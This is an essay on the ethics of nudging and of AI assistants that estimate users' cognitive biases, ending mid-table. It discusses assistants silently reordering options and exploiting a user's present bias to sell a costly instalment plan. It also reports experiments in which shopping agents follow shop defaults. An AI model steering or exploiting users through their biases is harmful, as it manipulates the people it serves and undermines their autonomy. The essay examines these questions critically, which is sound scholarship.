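# Ethics of nudging and AI assistants that model users' biases

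## What nudging is and how an assistant could do it

Nudging means steering people's choices by arranging how the options appear to them, while leaving every option open and its price roughly unchanged. It draws on research into cognitive biases, the systematic ways people's judgements and choices depart from some standard of rationality. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the case for nudging in 2003 and popularised it with a book in 2008. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (Hansen and Jespersen, 2013) describes how quickly governments took it up. Within a few years, Sunstein had advised Barack Obama on regulation, and Thaler was advising the British government's Behavioural Insights Team, known as the "Nudge Unit". Economists, lawyers and philosophers have argued ever since over whether anyone should steer people through their biases, even for their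 own good.

An employer who redesigns a pension form changes it for the whole staff, but an AI assistant that has talked with one person for months can estimate that person's biases and fit its wording, its timing and the order of its suggestions to those biases.

### The cafeteria and the pension form

In the founding example of nudging, from *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003), the director of a company cafeteria discovers that the order of the food affects what people choose. She could arrange the food to make her customers best off, arrange it at random, or maliciously arrange it to make them as obese as possible, but she has to put it in some order. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) adds a strategy that seems respectful, which is to give people whatever they would choose on their own. She may be unable to follow it, because if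 people tend to take what comes early in the line, they may have no choice that is independent of the order.

Thaler and Sunstein (2008), in *Nudge*, give the director a name, Carolyn, and a city school system to feed, and her rearrangements raise or lower the consumption of many foods by as much as 25 percent. (Carolyn is fictional, so the 25 percent is an illustration and not a finding.)

Many American employers offer a retirement savings plan called a 401(k), which new employees usually have to fill in a form to join. Under automatic enrolment, they receive the same information but are in the plan unless they opt out. Thaler and Sunstein cite a 2001 study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea in which this change raised initial enrolment from 49 percent to 86 percent. Part of the increase is due to timing, since most employees eventually join anyway when the employer also contributes. Still,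 the effect is very large for a change that took nothing away from anybody. Thaler and Sunstein offer two explanations without choosing between them. People put off paperwork, and they also seem to read the default as a sign that somebody has thought about what suits most employees.

Carolyn and the employer are both "choice architects". Choice architecture is everything about how a choice is presented, including the order of the options, their descriptions, the effort each one takes, and what happens if the person does nothing. The book defines a nudge as "any aspect of the choice architecture" that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any options, while leaving economic incentives largely unchanged. A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food isn't, because it forbids an option.

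Critics found two gaps in this definition that matter for assistants. One is that the only incentives it rules out are economic. Hansen and Jespersen point out that, read literally, it would count a 10,000-volt electric shock as a nudge, because a shock is not an economic incentive. They adopt a revision by the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, which also rules out influences that make an option take much more time or trouble, or bring much greater social sanctions. An assistant rarely sets prices, but it can easily make an option tiresome to choose. Under the revised definition, it is not nudging if it asks six more questions before showing the product it is steering the user away from.

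The other gap in the definition concerns intention. Thaler and Sunstein allow for accidental nudges. Their example is an employer who pays staff every two weeks instead of monthly and finds that they save more, because two months a year contain three pay cheques. Hansen and Jespersen want to keep the word for deliberate attempts at influence, since nobody can hold an accident responsible. They are right about responsibility, but the broader usage is probably more useful for assistants, because a system can acquire a habit of steering users in training that nobody at the company intended, and a definition limited to deliberate influence would exclude that habit.

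Libertarian paternalism uses nudges. It is paternalist because it holds that employers, governments and other institutions may legitimately try to influence people's behaviour to improve their lives, and libertarian because it holds that people should stay free to go their own way and be able to do so easily. Hansen and Jespersen stress that nudging is separable from libertarian paternalism, since nudging is a means and libertarian paternalism restricts the ends it may serve. For example, a supermarket that puts chocolate beside the till is nudging its customers, but not paternalistically. Schmauder, Karpus and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Nudging*, sort nudges by beneficiary into pro-self, pro-social and pro-nudger, and note that one nudge can be partly for the customer and partly for the firm. Nudges from a commercial assistant will often serve both.

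### "As judged by themselves"

In their first 2003 article, Thaler and Sunstein wanted to measure whether people are better off as objectively as possible, and they did not assume that whatever people choose must be good for them. Their 2008 book calls a policy paternalistic if it tries to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". The quoted phrase was an addition, and much of the ethical argument since has depended on it.

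Thaler and Sunstein mean here the decisions people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. If they meant the judgement people express at the moment of choosing, every choice would be correct and no nudge would ever help. Their example is an employee called Janet, who put $1,000 into her retirement plan last year and has forgotten to fill in this year's form. Thaler and Sunstein would ask whether reflective employees in Janet's position would want the employer to carry over the $1,000 or reset the contribution to zero. The answer varies with the benefit. For subsidised health insurance, it is clearly last year's choice. For an account that covers expenses such as child care, and whose unspent money the employee loses at year's end, it is probably zero.

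Schmidt and Engelen (2020), in *The ethics of nudging*, connect this standard with what defenders call means paternalism: the nudger helps people reach ends they already have and does not supply new ones. The line is cleaner in some cases than in others. Sunstein (2017), in *‘Better Off, as Judged by Themselves’*, separates people who have clear preferences beforehand, people with a self-control problem, and people who would be content with the result of more than one nudge. For people of the last sort the standard doesn't pick a winner, since opposite nudges could both pass. (The economist Robert Sugden goes further: Sugden (2018), in *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, argues that the book switches between two readings of the phrase and owes some of its persuasive power to the switch.)

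### Automatic and reflective thinking

Thaler and Sunstein use a distinction from psychology to explain why nudges work. The Automatic System is fast, effortless and mostly unconscious, and people use it when they duck a ball coming at their head. The Reflective System is slow, effortful and self-aware, and people use it to multiply 411 by 37. People make many mistakes by relying on the Automatic System when a problem needs the Reflective System. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people's first answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Schmidt and Engelen warn that this two-system picture is controversial and probably too simple, though they still find it a useful starting point.

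Hansen and Jespersen argue that only some nudges bypass people's reasoning. On their account, all nudges affect automatic thinking, but they differ in whether they also influence deliberate choice. A type 1 nudge changes behaviour without involving deliberate choice. For example, when road planners narrow the side-lines, drivers slow down before they have thought about why. A type 2 nudge acts on automatic thinking to influence a deliberate choice, either by directing attention or by supplying the premises from which the person then reasons.

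They combine this with a second distinction, between transparent and non-transparent nudges. A nudge is transparent if the person being nudged can reasonably be expected to work out from the nudge itself what it is for and how it works.

| | Aim and method easy to work out | Aim and method hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2: acts on a deliberate choice | "Look right" painted on a London street | A doctor's choice between survival rates and death rates |
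| Type 1: acts without a deliberate choice | Fake speed bumps painted on a road in Philadelphia | Stripes on Chicago's Lake Shore Drive that make drivers feel they are speeding up |

The Philadelphia bumps reduced average speeds from 38 to 23 miles an hour within a month, and any driver who had crossed one could see what the planners were doing. The doctor's case is more relevant to assistants. Sunstein and Thaler report that patients are far more likely to accept an operation if they hear that 90 percent of patients are alive after five years than if they hear that 10 percent are dead, and that this framing influences doctors too. The patient still deliberates from true premises, but someone else selected them.

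An assistant works mainly through words that a person reads and considers, so most of its nudges will be of type 2, and hidden ones will be easy to produce. But when a user tells an assistant to order "whatever you think", the assistant's choice becomes the default, and defaults can work without any deliberation. Whether a default is transparent depends on whether people notice it. Hansen and Jespersen count a printer that switches to double-sided pages as transparent, because people see the result when they pick up the pages, and a switch to automatic registration for organ donation as non-transparent, because hardly anyone thinks about it.

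### A refrigerator and a present bias

Suppose a user asks an assistant to help them buy a refrigerator. Two models work equally well, but the more efficient one costs $300 more and saves $60 a year in electricity for ten years. This trade-off is common in buying appliances, and NBER's *Individual Discount Rates and Energy-Efficient Purchasing* (2015) reports the usual result that more patient people are more willing to pay for efficiency.

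Over ten years the savings come to $600, but money that arrives later is usually worth less to people than money now. Economists represent steady impatience with a discount factor, δ (delta), so that a benefit t years away gets the weight δ^t. Take δ = 0.95. The savings are then worth

60 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 60 × 7.62 ≈ $457

today. That beats $300 by a comfortable $157, so the user should buy the efficient model.

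Present bias is extra weight on whatever happens now, over and above steady discounting. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, give the standard formula. Anything that happens now has a weight of 1, and anything t years away has the weight βδ^t, where β (beta) is a number no greater than 1. If β is 1, the formula reduces to steady discounting. If β is below 1, the entire future shrinks by that proportion as soon as it competes with the present. Give the user a β of 0.6 and the savings feel like 0.6 × 457, or about $274. The price difference falls due today and still feels like $300. The user refuses. (In this example anybody with a β below about 0.66 would do the same.)

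Whether the refusal is a mistake or simply what the user wants depends on the standard used to judge it. A year before the purchase, the price and the savings are both in the future, so β shrinks both equally and doesn't affect the comparison. The user sincerely plans to buy the efficient model, then refuses it in the shop a year later. O'Donoghue and Rabin side with the plan by proposing to judge people's welfare with β set to 1, though they acknowledge that economists have not agreed on a criterion. In the example, "should buy" means "should buy by that standard". They also distinguish "sophisticated" people, who foresee their own change of mind, from "naïve" people, who don't and who can promise hundreds of times to start a diet tomorrow. A sophisticated user might ask an assistant for help keeping to the plan, but a naïve one wouldn't see the need.

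A lower δ, without β, explains impatience over short periods very poorly. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider a man who cares only 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow. If he discounted every day at that rate, the effect would compound to 0.99^365, and he would care about forty times as much about now as about a year from now. Nobody discounts the future that heavily. It is much less clear whether a lower δ alone could explain the refusal, since that choice involves ten years of electricity bills. Whether an assistant could tell a low β from a low δ, or from a plain dislike of spending, is another hard problem.

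The formula can mislead when applied to money, because present bias concerns when people feel the pleasure or the pain, and O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that this is often not when they pay. The refrigerator calculation holds only if the user is so short of cash that spending $300 means giving up $300 worth of other things this month, and if the user enjoys each year's $60 as it arrives. If the $300 came instead out of savings that the user would otherwise have spent years from now, β would shrink the cost along with the benefit, and even a user with a β of 0.6 would buy. To predict what the user will do, the assistant would need to know something about the user's finances as well as the bias.

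### Where the assistant's estimate comes from

An assistant's bias model of a user is its estimate of which biases the user has, how strong they are and when they operate. The assistant can build this model from several ordinary sources of information.

Stored conversations are the most obvious source of evidence about a user's biases. They may mention a gym membership the user gave up twice, or a late fee the user swore would be the last. Past choices are more informative if they are of the right kinds. O'Donoghue and Rabin explain that estimating β and δ separately requires some choices between now and later, and others between two later dates. Their example is a household that borrows on credit cards to spend today while saving for retirement. The borrowing mostly reflects β, and the saving mostly reflects δ. An assistant with access to a user's accounts could see both the borrowing and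 the saving.

The assistant could also ask users when they would rather do an unpleasant task. Experimenters have moved to this kind of question from choices such as $100 today or $110 next month, which are a poor test because someone who isn't short of cash should take whichever sum is worth more and spend it when they like. The assistant could also draw inferences from the dialogue. A user who writes "I can't face another big bill this month" has told it something about their cash, their β, or both.

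An assistant's model of a user's biases might be a readable stored note that the user balks at upfront costs, or only a learned tendency to phrase things differently for different users. Schmauder and colleagues describe an AI agent that watched people's early moves in a simple gambling game and adapted its strategy to each player. They worry that when such a system works, the people who deploy it may not know which quirk of human judgement it is exploiting.

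### Five things the assistant might do

So the assistant suspects that this user has a β of around 0.6 and is about to turn down the efficient refrigerator. It could:

- state the facts: $300 more today, $60 less every year, so the difference pays for itself in five years and the machine should last ten;
- name the suspected bias, telling the user that upfront costs seem to weigh heavily in their decisions and asking whether that is happening here;
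- teach a way of comparing costs, such as adding ten years of electricity to each price tag, which the user can apply next time to a boiler or a car;
- put the efficient model first in the list and make no comment;
- use the same bias to sell an instalment plan.

The instalment plan deserves some arithmetic, because it is less crude than it sounds. Say the shop offers to cover the $300 in return for nothing today and $55 a year for ten years. That is $550 for a $300 difference. Discounted steadily, the payments cost the user about $419, but through a β of 0.6 they feel like about $252, which is less than $300 in cash and also less than the $274 that the savings feel like. The user signs. By the long-run standard the user is now $38 better off than with the cheap refrigerator and $119 worse off than if they had just paid. The bias that hid the value of the savings has hidden the cost of the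 loan, and the lender keeps most of the gain. (On a purchase that pleases at once, like a television, the same pitch could easily leave the user worse off than buying nothing.)

Not all of these are nudges. Silent ordering is a nudge in the cafeteria sense, and a hidden one. It is type 2 if the user goes on to compare the models, and closer to type 1 if the user just takes whatever is on top. Teaching the comparison is what psychologists call a boost, an intervention that improves a person's own skill at deciding. The instalment plan changes the terms of payment, so the loan itself falls outside the definition, but leading with "nothing to pay today" still steers by presentation. Whether stating the facts counts as a nudge is contested. Schmidt and Engelen exclude plain information, partly because it raises none of the worries critics have about nudging, while Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism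 after behavioral economics*, still counts warnings, reminders and labels as nudges. Naming the bias resembles a warning, though ordinary warnings are about the product rather than the customer.

Sunstein sees three camps in the debate today. Coercive paternalists think the evidence on bias justifies mandates and bans, and they would probably take the inefficient refrigerator off the market, which an assistant cannot do. Libertarian paternalists favour nudges and should have no objection in principle to silent ordering. Antipaternalists accept boosts at most, and would have the assistant offer only the facts and the lesson. No camp defends the loan as a kindness, but some arguments for nudging would permit it if applied carelessly, such as that the user keeps every option and ends up better off than if left alone.

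All three camps developed their positions with someone like Carolyn in mind, who sets out one arrangement for many people where anyone can see it. An assistant can prepare a different arrangement for each user according to that user's weaknesses, and can do so for millions of people at once. Its reasons may be unreadable to both the user and the developer. The question is which of the five acts the arguments about nudging permit, and whether those arguments still hold with such personalisation, scale and opacity.

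## The case for assistants that correct bias

Sunstein sees personalisation as the main reason to want an assistant that steers people. He sketched the case in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), developed it in *Brave New World* (2025) and connected it with liberal philosophy in *Liberal AI* (2026). He argues that somebody or something always arranges people's choices, and that using one arrangement for everybody helps some people and hurts others. In his view, an AI system with information about each person can help those who are making mistakes and leave the rest alone, while everyone stays free to ignore it.

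### Some arrangement is unavoidable

Carolyn has to put the food in some order. Sunstein argues in *Nudging and Choice Architecture* that everyone is in a similar position. Weather, customs, markets, companies and governments all influence what people choose, so he considers it "pointless to object to choice architecture or nudging as such". People can still object to particular nudges. Similarly, an assistant asked about refrigerators has to name one model first and choose how to describe it.

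This step refutes the objection that an assistant should have no influence on its users, but it doesn't show that any order is better than another. To argue for putting the efficient refrigerator first, Sunstein needs evidence about what makes people better off.

### One label for everybody

*Brave New World* starts with three kinds of information that reach everyone alike: calorie counts on menus, household energy reports, and graphic warnings on sugary drinks. On average, all three change behaviour in the direction their designers wanted, but Sunstein worries about whose behaviour changes.

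Thunström (2019), in *Welfare effects of nudges*, asked 417 Americans to imagine choosing between two $12 pasta dishes in a restaurant, one with 500 calories and one with 1,000. The survey always assigned the 1,000 calories to the dish the person preferred. Thunström showed the calorie counts to some people and not others, then asked how much extra they would pay for their preferred dish. The counts reduced this amount only among people with high self-control about eating, who would pay $6.70 extra without the counts and $4.43 with them. People with low self-control would pay $5.15 without the counts and $5.34 with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

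The evidence is limited. The meals were imaginary, the comparison included only 106 people with high self-control, and the difference in response by self-control was barely statistically significant. Sunstein also suggests that labels may make people who don't change their diet "sad and ashamed". Thunström found that people with low self-control were more likely to feel bad about calorie counts, but the link was weak, and 42 percent of the whole sample expected to feel good about them, compared with 21 percent who expected to feel bad. On average, people would pay 39 cents for the information. The label therefore probably does some good overall but helps the people it was meant for the least.

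Sunstein cites work by the economists Hunt Allcott and Judd Kessler, who found that households would on average pay to receive energy reports, but that some would pay not to receive them. He says automatic enrolment, which he has long championed, also affects people differently. It may do nothing for employees who would have joined the plan anyway, and it may harm those who lose by joining and never get round to opting out.

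### Why an average effect is not a welfare effect

*When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical market with two types of sugary-drink consumers. "Inattentives" drink too much because they don't think about their health, and "health nuts" already drink the amount that is right for them. In an invented example of what can go wrong, a sugary drink costs $1, and 100 people are deciding whether to buy one. A health department then puts a warning label on it.

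| | 60 inattentive people | 40 careful people |
|---|---|---|
| What the drink is really worth to each, counting their health | $0.60 | $1.50 |
| What each thinks it is worth before the label | $1.40 | $1.50 |
| What each thinks it is worth after the label | $1.30 | $0.90 |

Before the label, everybody buys. Each inattentive person loses 40 cents by it and each careful person gains 50 cents, so the 100 people are $4 worse off in total than if nobody had bought anything. After the label, the inattentive still buy, because $1.30 is more than the price, and the careful stop. Sales have fallen by 40 percent, which the health department would report as a success. But the 100 people are now $24 worse off than if nobody had bought anything, because the label has stopped only the purchases that were doing somebody good. A label that stopped 40 of the inattentive instead would have reduced sales by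 exactly the same amount and made people $16 better off. (These sums leave out any costs that drinkers impose on others, which would count in favour of lower sales.)

The label even reduced people's average overvaluation of the drink, from 48 cents to 18 cents. But it widened the gap between the two groups' errors from 80 cents to $1.30. Allcott and colleagues show that the welfare effect of a nudge depends on this spread as well as on the average. If the government already taxes the drink at the ideal rate, the average no longer matters, because the tax has brought total sales to the right level and a label can help only by changing who buys.

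Allcott and colleagues then tested labels that governments or researchers had proposed or used. In an online experiment, 2,619 people chose between sugary drinks and sugar-free ones of similar flavour, and about a fifth of them received a drink they had chosen. The researchers estimated each person's bias from a nutrition quiz and from whether the person reported drinking more soda than they should. By this estimate, people overvalued a twelve-pack of sugary drinks by $2.56 on average. All the labels lowered demand, but they lowered it more among people with less bias. A graphic warning lowered demand more than an enlarged nutrition table did, but it was worse for welfare because its effects varied more from person to person and were smaller for more biased people. Overall, the drink labels did slightly more good than harm without a tax, but they did harm when combined with an ideal tax.

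A parallel experiment asked 1,267 car owners how much they would pay to lease a car that does 23 miles to the gallon and others that do 30. The labels' effects on people bore no statistical relation to how biased those people were. One of the four labels gave the fuel cost at the participant's own mileage and local petrol price. But Sunstein's argument depends on showing a label only to people who are making a mistake, which is different from putting a person's own figures on it.

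Allcott and colleagues doubt that their exact estimates would hold outside their experiments, and the estimates of bias about drinks rest on strong assumptions. But even if these estimates are wrong, it follows from the arithmetic that showing a nudge helps people requires finding out whose behavior it changes.

### Aiming help at the people who need it

A choice engine, as Sunstein defines it, takes some information about people and their preferences and recommends what they ought to choose. Someone might ask for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and runs for eight hours. A language model can serve as a choice engine, though AI isn't required, and Sunstein was pleased with ChatGPT's advice on large dogs and mid-size cars. He mainly wants choice engines to reduce "internalities", which are harms that people do to their future selves. An engine for car buyers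 could ask how they drive and what they like, factor in running costs, and rank three cars as Good, Better and Best.

The example of the 100 drinkers shows how much targeting could be worth. Suppose a stronger warning stops anybody who sees it. Showing it to everyone saves the inattentive a total of $24 and costs the careful a total of $20, for a net gain of $4. Showing it only to the inattentive gains the full $24. Suppose instead that an assistant has to guess who is inattentive, and guesses right for 80 percent of each group. It warns 48 inattentive people and 8 careful ones, for a net gain of $15.20. So a bias model can be wrong quite often and still do much better than a uniform warning.

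It is a large assumption, though, that a stronger warning would work. Choosing who receives a message doesn't make it more effective. If a restaurant had shown Thunström's calorie counts only to diners with low self-control, it would have spared everyone else without helping the diners who saw them. An assistant would have to find something that does influence these diners, and the evidence on labels suggests that this will often be something other than information. Personalisation could therefore mean stronger steering for the people with the least self-control. Sunstein's argument depends on tailoring the intervention at least as much as on choosing who receives it, and the findings he starts from don't show that such tailoring works.

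It is also unclear how much bias there is to correct. Sunstein cites a study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues of how car buyers responded to the correction of a misstated fuel economy figure. The buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as worth only 16 to 39 cents of purchase price. If present bias were the only cause, β would be between 0.16 and 0.39, but inattentive buyers would produce the same numbers. Sunstein also cites studies in which buyers respond readily to petrol prices, and others in which thorough information about fuel economy doesn't change what people buy. Those results are what one would expect if most buyers were already making informed choices.

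Under Obama, the US Department of Transportation estimated that new fuel economy standards would bring $633 billion in benefits over fifteen years, including $529 billion that drivers would save on fuel. On standard economic assumptions, those savings shouldn't count, because drivers who wanted them could have bought an efficient car without a standard. They count if drivers are making a mistake. But a standard applies to every buyer, including those who knowingly prefer a less efficient car. Sunstein suggests that choice engines might be the better tool, or might help people choose among the cars that a standard still allows.

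### How hard an engine may push

A choice engine that only offers a menu of suitable options is not paternalistic. Sunstein says paternalistic engines may be mildly, moderately or highly so. He doesn't define the mild kind, but it would presumably include an engine that marks one refrigerator "Best For You" and shows the others on request. A moderately paternalistic engine puts obstacles in the way of choices it rates as bad, such as "are you sure you want to?" questions and extra clicks. Sunstein calls these "light patterns", in contrast to "dark patterns", which are design tricks that harm consumers. A highly paternalistic engine forbids the choice or makes it extremely difficult.

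The moderate grade may already go beyond nudging. Enough extra questions and clicks would no longer count as a nudge under Hausman and Welch's definition, so arguments for nudges wouldn't be enough to justify an engine that uses them.

Personalisation also removes one of the usual reasons to stop at the mild grade. Sunstein has argued that nudges often do better than mandates where people differ, because a mandate also binds people who were choosing well. An assistant with an accurate bias model could avoid this by refusing the purchase only to users who are making a mistake. This argument therefore counts against all uniform rules, but it doesn't by itself protect anyone's freedom to choose badly. Sunstein turns to Mill and Hayek to defend that freedom.

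### Mill, Hayek and who knows best

Sunstein takes "epistemic" reasons for freedom from John Stuart Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek. On this reading, officials should leave people alone largely because officials know too little. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people know their own circumstances far better than anyone else can, and that outsiders who interfere have to rely on "general presumptions", which may be wrong or not fit the case. Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", and that this knowledge is scattered among millions of people, so no central planner can collect it.

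An assistant knows more about a user than an official would. It may have a record of purchases that the user has forgotten, and it can do calculations that the user would skip. Sunstein concludes that a personalised choice engine can answer Mill's worry that officials rely on presumptions about people in general, because the engine uses facts about the individual user. Users still care about different things, and they make the final decision.

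Mill's argument probably supports Sunstein less than he wants. A bias model still relies on general presumptions. A user's giving up a gym membership twice is a fact about that user, but the rule that turns it into a β of 0.6 comes from studies of other people. In the refrigerator case, the decisive fact is whether the $300 would come out of this month's spending or long-term savings. That is the sort of local knowledge Hayek had in mind, and the assistant may not have it unless it asks.

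If people should choose for themselves only because they know best what is good for them, the case for letting them choose weakens as the assistant learns more about them. Sunstein seems to see this problem. *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord's reply to *Liberal AI* for the Cosmos Institute, quotes him as saying that "the words of On Liberty are epistemic, but the music is romantic", and McCord objects that Mill also valued choosing because it develops the chooser's judgement. Justifying an opt-out from a very well-informed assistant requires a reason like this, which doesn't depend on the user knowing best.

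### Whether an assistant has a neutral option

Hausman and Welch argue that deliberate influence is not harmless just because some influence is unavoidable. An unplanned order of dishes may sway a customer as much as a planned one, but only the planned order involves somebody using the customer's weakness to get a result.

This distinction is harder to apply to an assistant, since training can produce a habit of steering that nobody planned. Mills (2022), in *The autonomous choice architect*, argues that people, above all those who program it, remain responsible for automated choice architecture. That seems right, though a developer may not know at first that its assistant tends to name expensive products before cheap ones. Once a test reveals the tendency, leaving it in place is the developer's decision.

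Defenders of nudging can reasonably reply to Hausman and Welch that customers rarely see products in an unplanned order. The shop has already decided which refrigerator to show at the top and where to put the "nothing to pay today" banner. If the assistant passes the page on unchanged, the user still gets the shop's steering. This is a strong reason for the assistant to do something, but a weaker reason to steer silently in the other direction, because it could instead point out what the shop is doing, or remove the banner and list the models by price.

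An assistant can also discuss a choice with the user. Carolyn can't discuss the food with every child in line, so arranging it is nearly the only tool she has. An assistant can give both costs of each refrigerator and ask how long the user expects to keep it. A medical assistant can give the survival rate and the death rate together. If no order seems better than another, the assistant can shuffle the list and tell the user it has done so.

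The assistant still isn't perfectly neutral, because facts have to come in some order and, since few people would read all of them, someone has to pick the three or four worth mentioning. But the assistant doesn't have to choose the order by estimating a particular user's weaknesses. It could do without a bias model, or use one only when the user asks for help with a bias. Carolyn's argument therefore excuses an assistant that states the facts in a sensible order, but not one that ranks refrigerators according to the user's β.

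The case for correcting bias is strongest when the user hands over the decision. An assistant told to order "whatever you think" must choose the product itself, and it has no reason to imitate the user's present bias. Even then, it can go by what the user has said they care about, and ask if they have said nothing.

### Nudging the assistant

Sunstein accepts that choice engines may have biases, including some that humans lack, and that sellers may build engines to exploit their customers. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 also suggest that even an honest assistant that shops on a person's behalf may be easier to steer than the person.

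Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave eight language models a game that other researchers had already tested on people. The player picks one of several baskets of prizes and can spend points to look inside them. In half of the games, the player can accept a default basket, which is the one with the most prizes. The default raised people's average score from about 161 points to 175. GPT-4o Mini scored 143 without the default, below the 150 that random choice earns, because it spent far too many points looking inside baskets. With the default it scored 179.5. Three other models got exactly the same score, which suggests that all four accepted the default nearly every time. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor showing them examples of human play removed their sensitivity to nudges. Accepting the default helped in this game, but it would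 have been a bad strategy if a seller had filled the basket.

The eight models are old, but newer ones behave similarly. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,600 shopping agents in a mock online grocery. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each had to buy six products for a dinner with friends, choosing between two versions of each product. Without a nudge, agents would by design pick the target version about half the time. When the shop preselected a version, agents kept it 92 percent of the time with reasoning switched off and 86 percent of the time with reasoning set to high. When the shop marked a version as having the highest customer satisfaction, agents chose it 96 percent of the time without reasoning and 98 percent with it. Both nudges influenced the agents more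 than they had influenced people in the original human experiment.

More reasoning therefore does not reduce the effect of every nudge. In one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, it cut the share of defaults kept from 84 percent to 48 percent, about what chance would give. But it made the average agent slightly more likely to follow the satisfaction badge.

These figures probably overstate the danger to users. Each agent's instructions were to select its "preferred product", with no mention of what the user liked. An agent that doesn't know the user's taste in tomatoes has little reason to reject a default, and a high satisfaction rating is some evidence of quality. In a better test, the user would state a preference and the shop would nudge the agent against it.

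How easily an assistant can be nudged also matters less for some tasks than for others. An assistant that works out ten years of electricity costs from two price tags does not discount future costs by β, and this is the help that Sunstein's present-biased buyer needs most. Nudges become a problem when the assistant compares appliances and buys one on the shop's own page. Everyone who uses the same AI model gets the same bias, whereas people's own biases vary. If ten million people shop through an assistant that keeps nearly every default, whoever sets the defaults nudges all ten million in the same direction. Sunstein wanted personalisation to replace this kind of uniform steering.

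## The case against steering people through their biases

Suppose the assistant correctly estimates the user's β and silently puts the efficient refrigerator at the top of the list, and the user buys it and is $157 better off. Many philosophers think the assistant has still wronged the user.

Hausman and Welch gave this objection its best-known form in 2010. They accept that a nudge hardly affects people's freedom, meaning the alternatives open to them, but argue that it can reduce their autonomy, meaning how far they "have control over their own evaluations and deliberation". Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes their article at length and adds that people who feel uneasy about nudges struggle to say why, though their unease often stems from this distinction.

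Hausman and Welch imagine a government that flashes "Brush your teeth!" on television screens too briefly for viewers to notice. They accept seat-belt laws, so they don't object to all paternalism, but they think the flashed message may threaten liberty, broadly understood, more than punishing drivers who don't buckle up. Unlike a viewer who brushes because of the message, a driver who buckles up to avoid a fine has considered the fine and made a decision.

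The political theorist Martin Wilkinson agrees that manipulation is in one way worse than coercion, because a coercive measure such as a tax at least leaves people to decide for themselves how to respond. He thinks manipulating people can wrong them even when it serves their interests or gets them to do what they would have done anyway. He still thinks a small amount of manipulation can be justified, as when painted lines prevent crashes by giving drivers an illusion of speed, but saving someone $157 on a refrigerator is a much weaker justification.

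*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) distinguishes two grounds for the objection. On Kantian grounds, manipulation takes away people's agency and insults their dignity. On welfarist grounds, it replaces the choice of the person who probably knows most with that of an outsider who knows less. The welfarist ground, which is Mill's point about knowledge again, weakens as the bias model improves, but the Kantian ground does not.

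### Whose ends and whose reasoning

Schmidt and Engelen distinguish several senses of "autonomy", two of which matter here. Volitional autonomy means that people's actions reflect ends that are truly their own. Rational agency concerns how people reach their decisions, whatever their ends. A nudge can respect one and not the other. If the user has wanted for years to cut the electricity bill, silent ordering serves that end but gives the user nothing to think about.

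Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, makes an objection of each kind. His example about ends is Save More Tomorrow, which asks employees to commit part of a future pay rise to their pensions. Suppose an employee sees no need, on reflection, to save more, but signs up anyway because the pay rise hasn't arrived yet. Signing up reveals a preference of a sort, but one that doesn't fit with the rest of what the employee cares about. Bovens compares it to signing a timeshare lease under the influence of a clever salesperson.

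He thinks a nudge that corrects ignorance, inertia, weakness of will or squeamishness brings the choice back into line with the person's overall preferences. But he hesitates to say that the person genuinely prefers the result if they would choose differently once the nudge was gone. The refrigerator user, for example, might balk again at the price of an efficient boiler.

Bovens objects to how nudged people reason, because they act on rules they couldn't endorse. Being first in a line doesn't make a dish worth eating. The objection applies even to people who nudge themselves. Bovens says that a dieter who moves the carrots to the front of the fridge has made an autonomous plan, but that taking the carrots because they are in front is still not an autonomous act.

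He also describes car buyers who add an expensive radio on the day they buy the car, though they would never pay that much for it a day later. When someone points this out, they try to be consistent, but some do so by refusing the radio and others by deciding that if it was worth the money on the day, it is worth the money afterwards. This is a good reason to distinguish naming a bias from correcting it. A user who is told that they seem to weigh upfront costs heavily may buy the efficient refrigerator or may decide that this month's cash really does matter more, whereas an assistant that silently reorders the options pushes them only towards the efficient one.

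### What counts as manipulation

Critics often call nudges manipulative, and whether they are right depends on the definition. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) defines manipulation as influence that doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Without the word "sufficiently", the definition would cover a friend who recommends a film in a cheerful voice. He deliberately leaves the word vague and works through cases. He considers it mild manipulation to tell people that a risk will triple when it will rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, but he doesn't consider a default manipulative if the official who sets it hides nothing. Often the sign of manipulation is that people justifiably feel betrayed when they find out what happened.

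Klenk (2024) argues in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that definitions of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason are both too broad and too narrow. People often accept testimony from a credible source without reasoning it through, and this isn't manipulation. Charm and peer pressure can also manipulate people whose reasoning is working normally.

Under a rival definition, manipulation is hidden influence, which the victim isn't aware of or couldn't easily become aware of. Klenk's counterexamples are an estate agent who bakes cookies before a viewing and a subscription that is exhausting to cancel. The buyer may know what the smell is for, and the subscriber knows that cancelling is hard.

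Klenk proposes that manipulation is influence that aims at an effect, using a method that wasn't chosen to show the person the reasons they have. He calls this indifference. The manipulator uses whatever works, which may include excellent arguments. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a politician who cares nothing for the environment but gives voters good arguments for protecting it, because these voters respond to good arguments.

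Applied to the five things the assistant might do about the refrigerator, the three definitions give different results:

| | Bypasses reasoning? | Hidden? | Indifferent to the user's reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | No | No | Only if it picked those facts because they sell |
| Name the suspected bias | No | No | Only if it did so to embarrass the user into buying |
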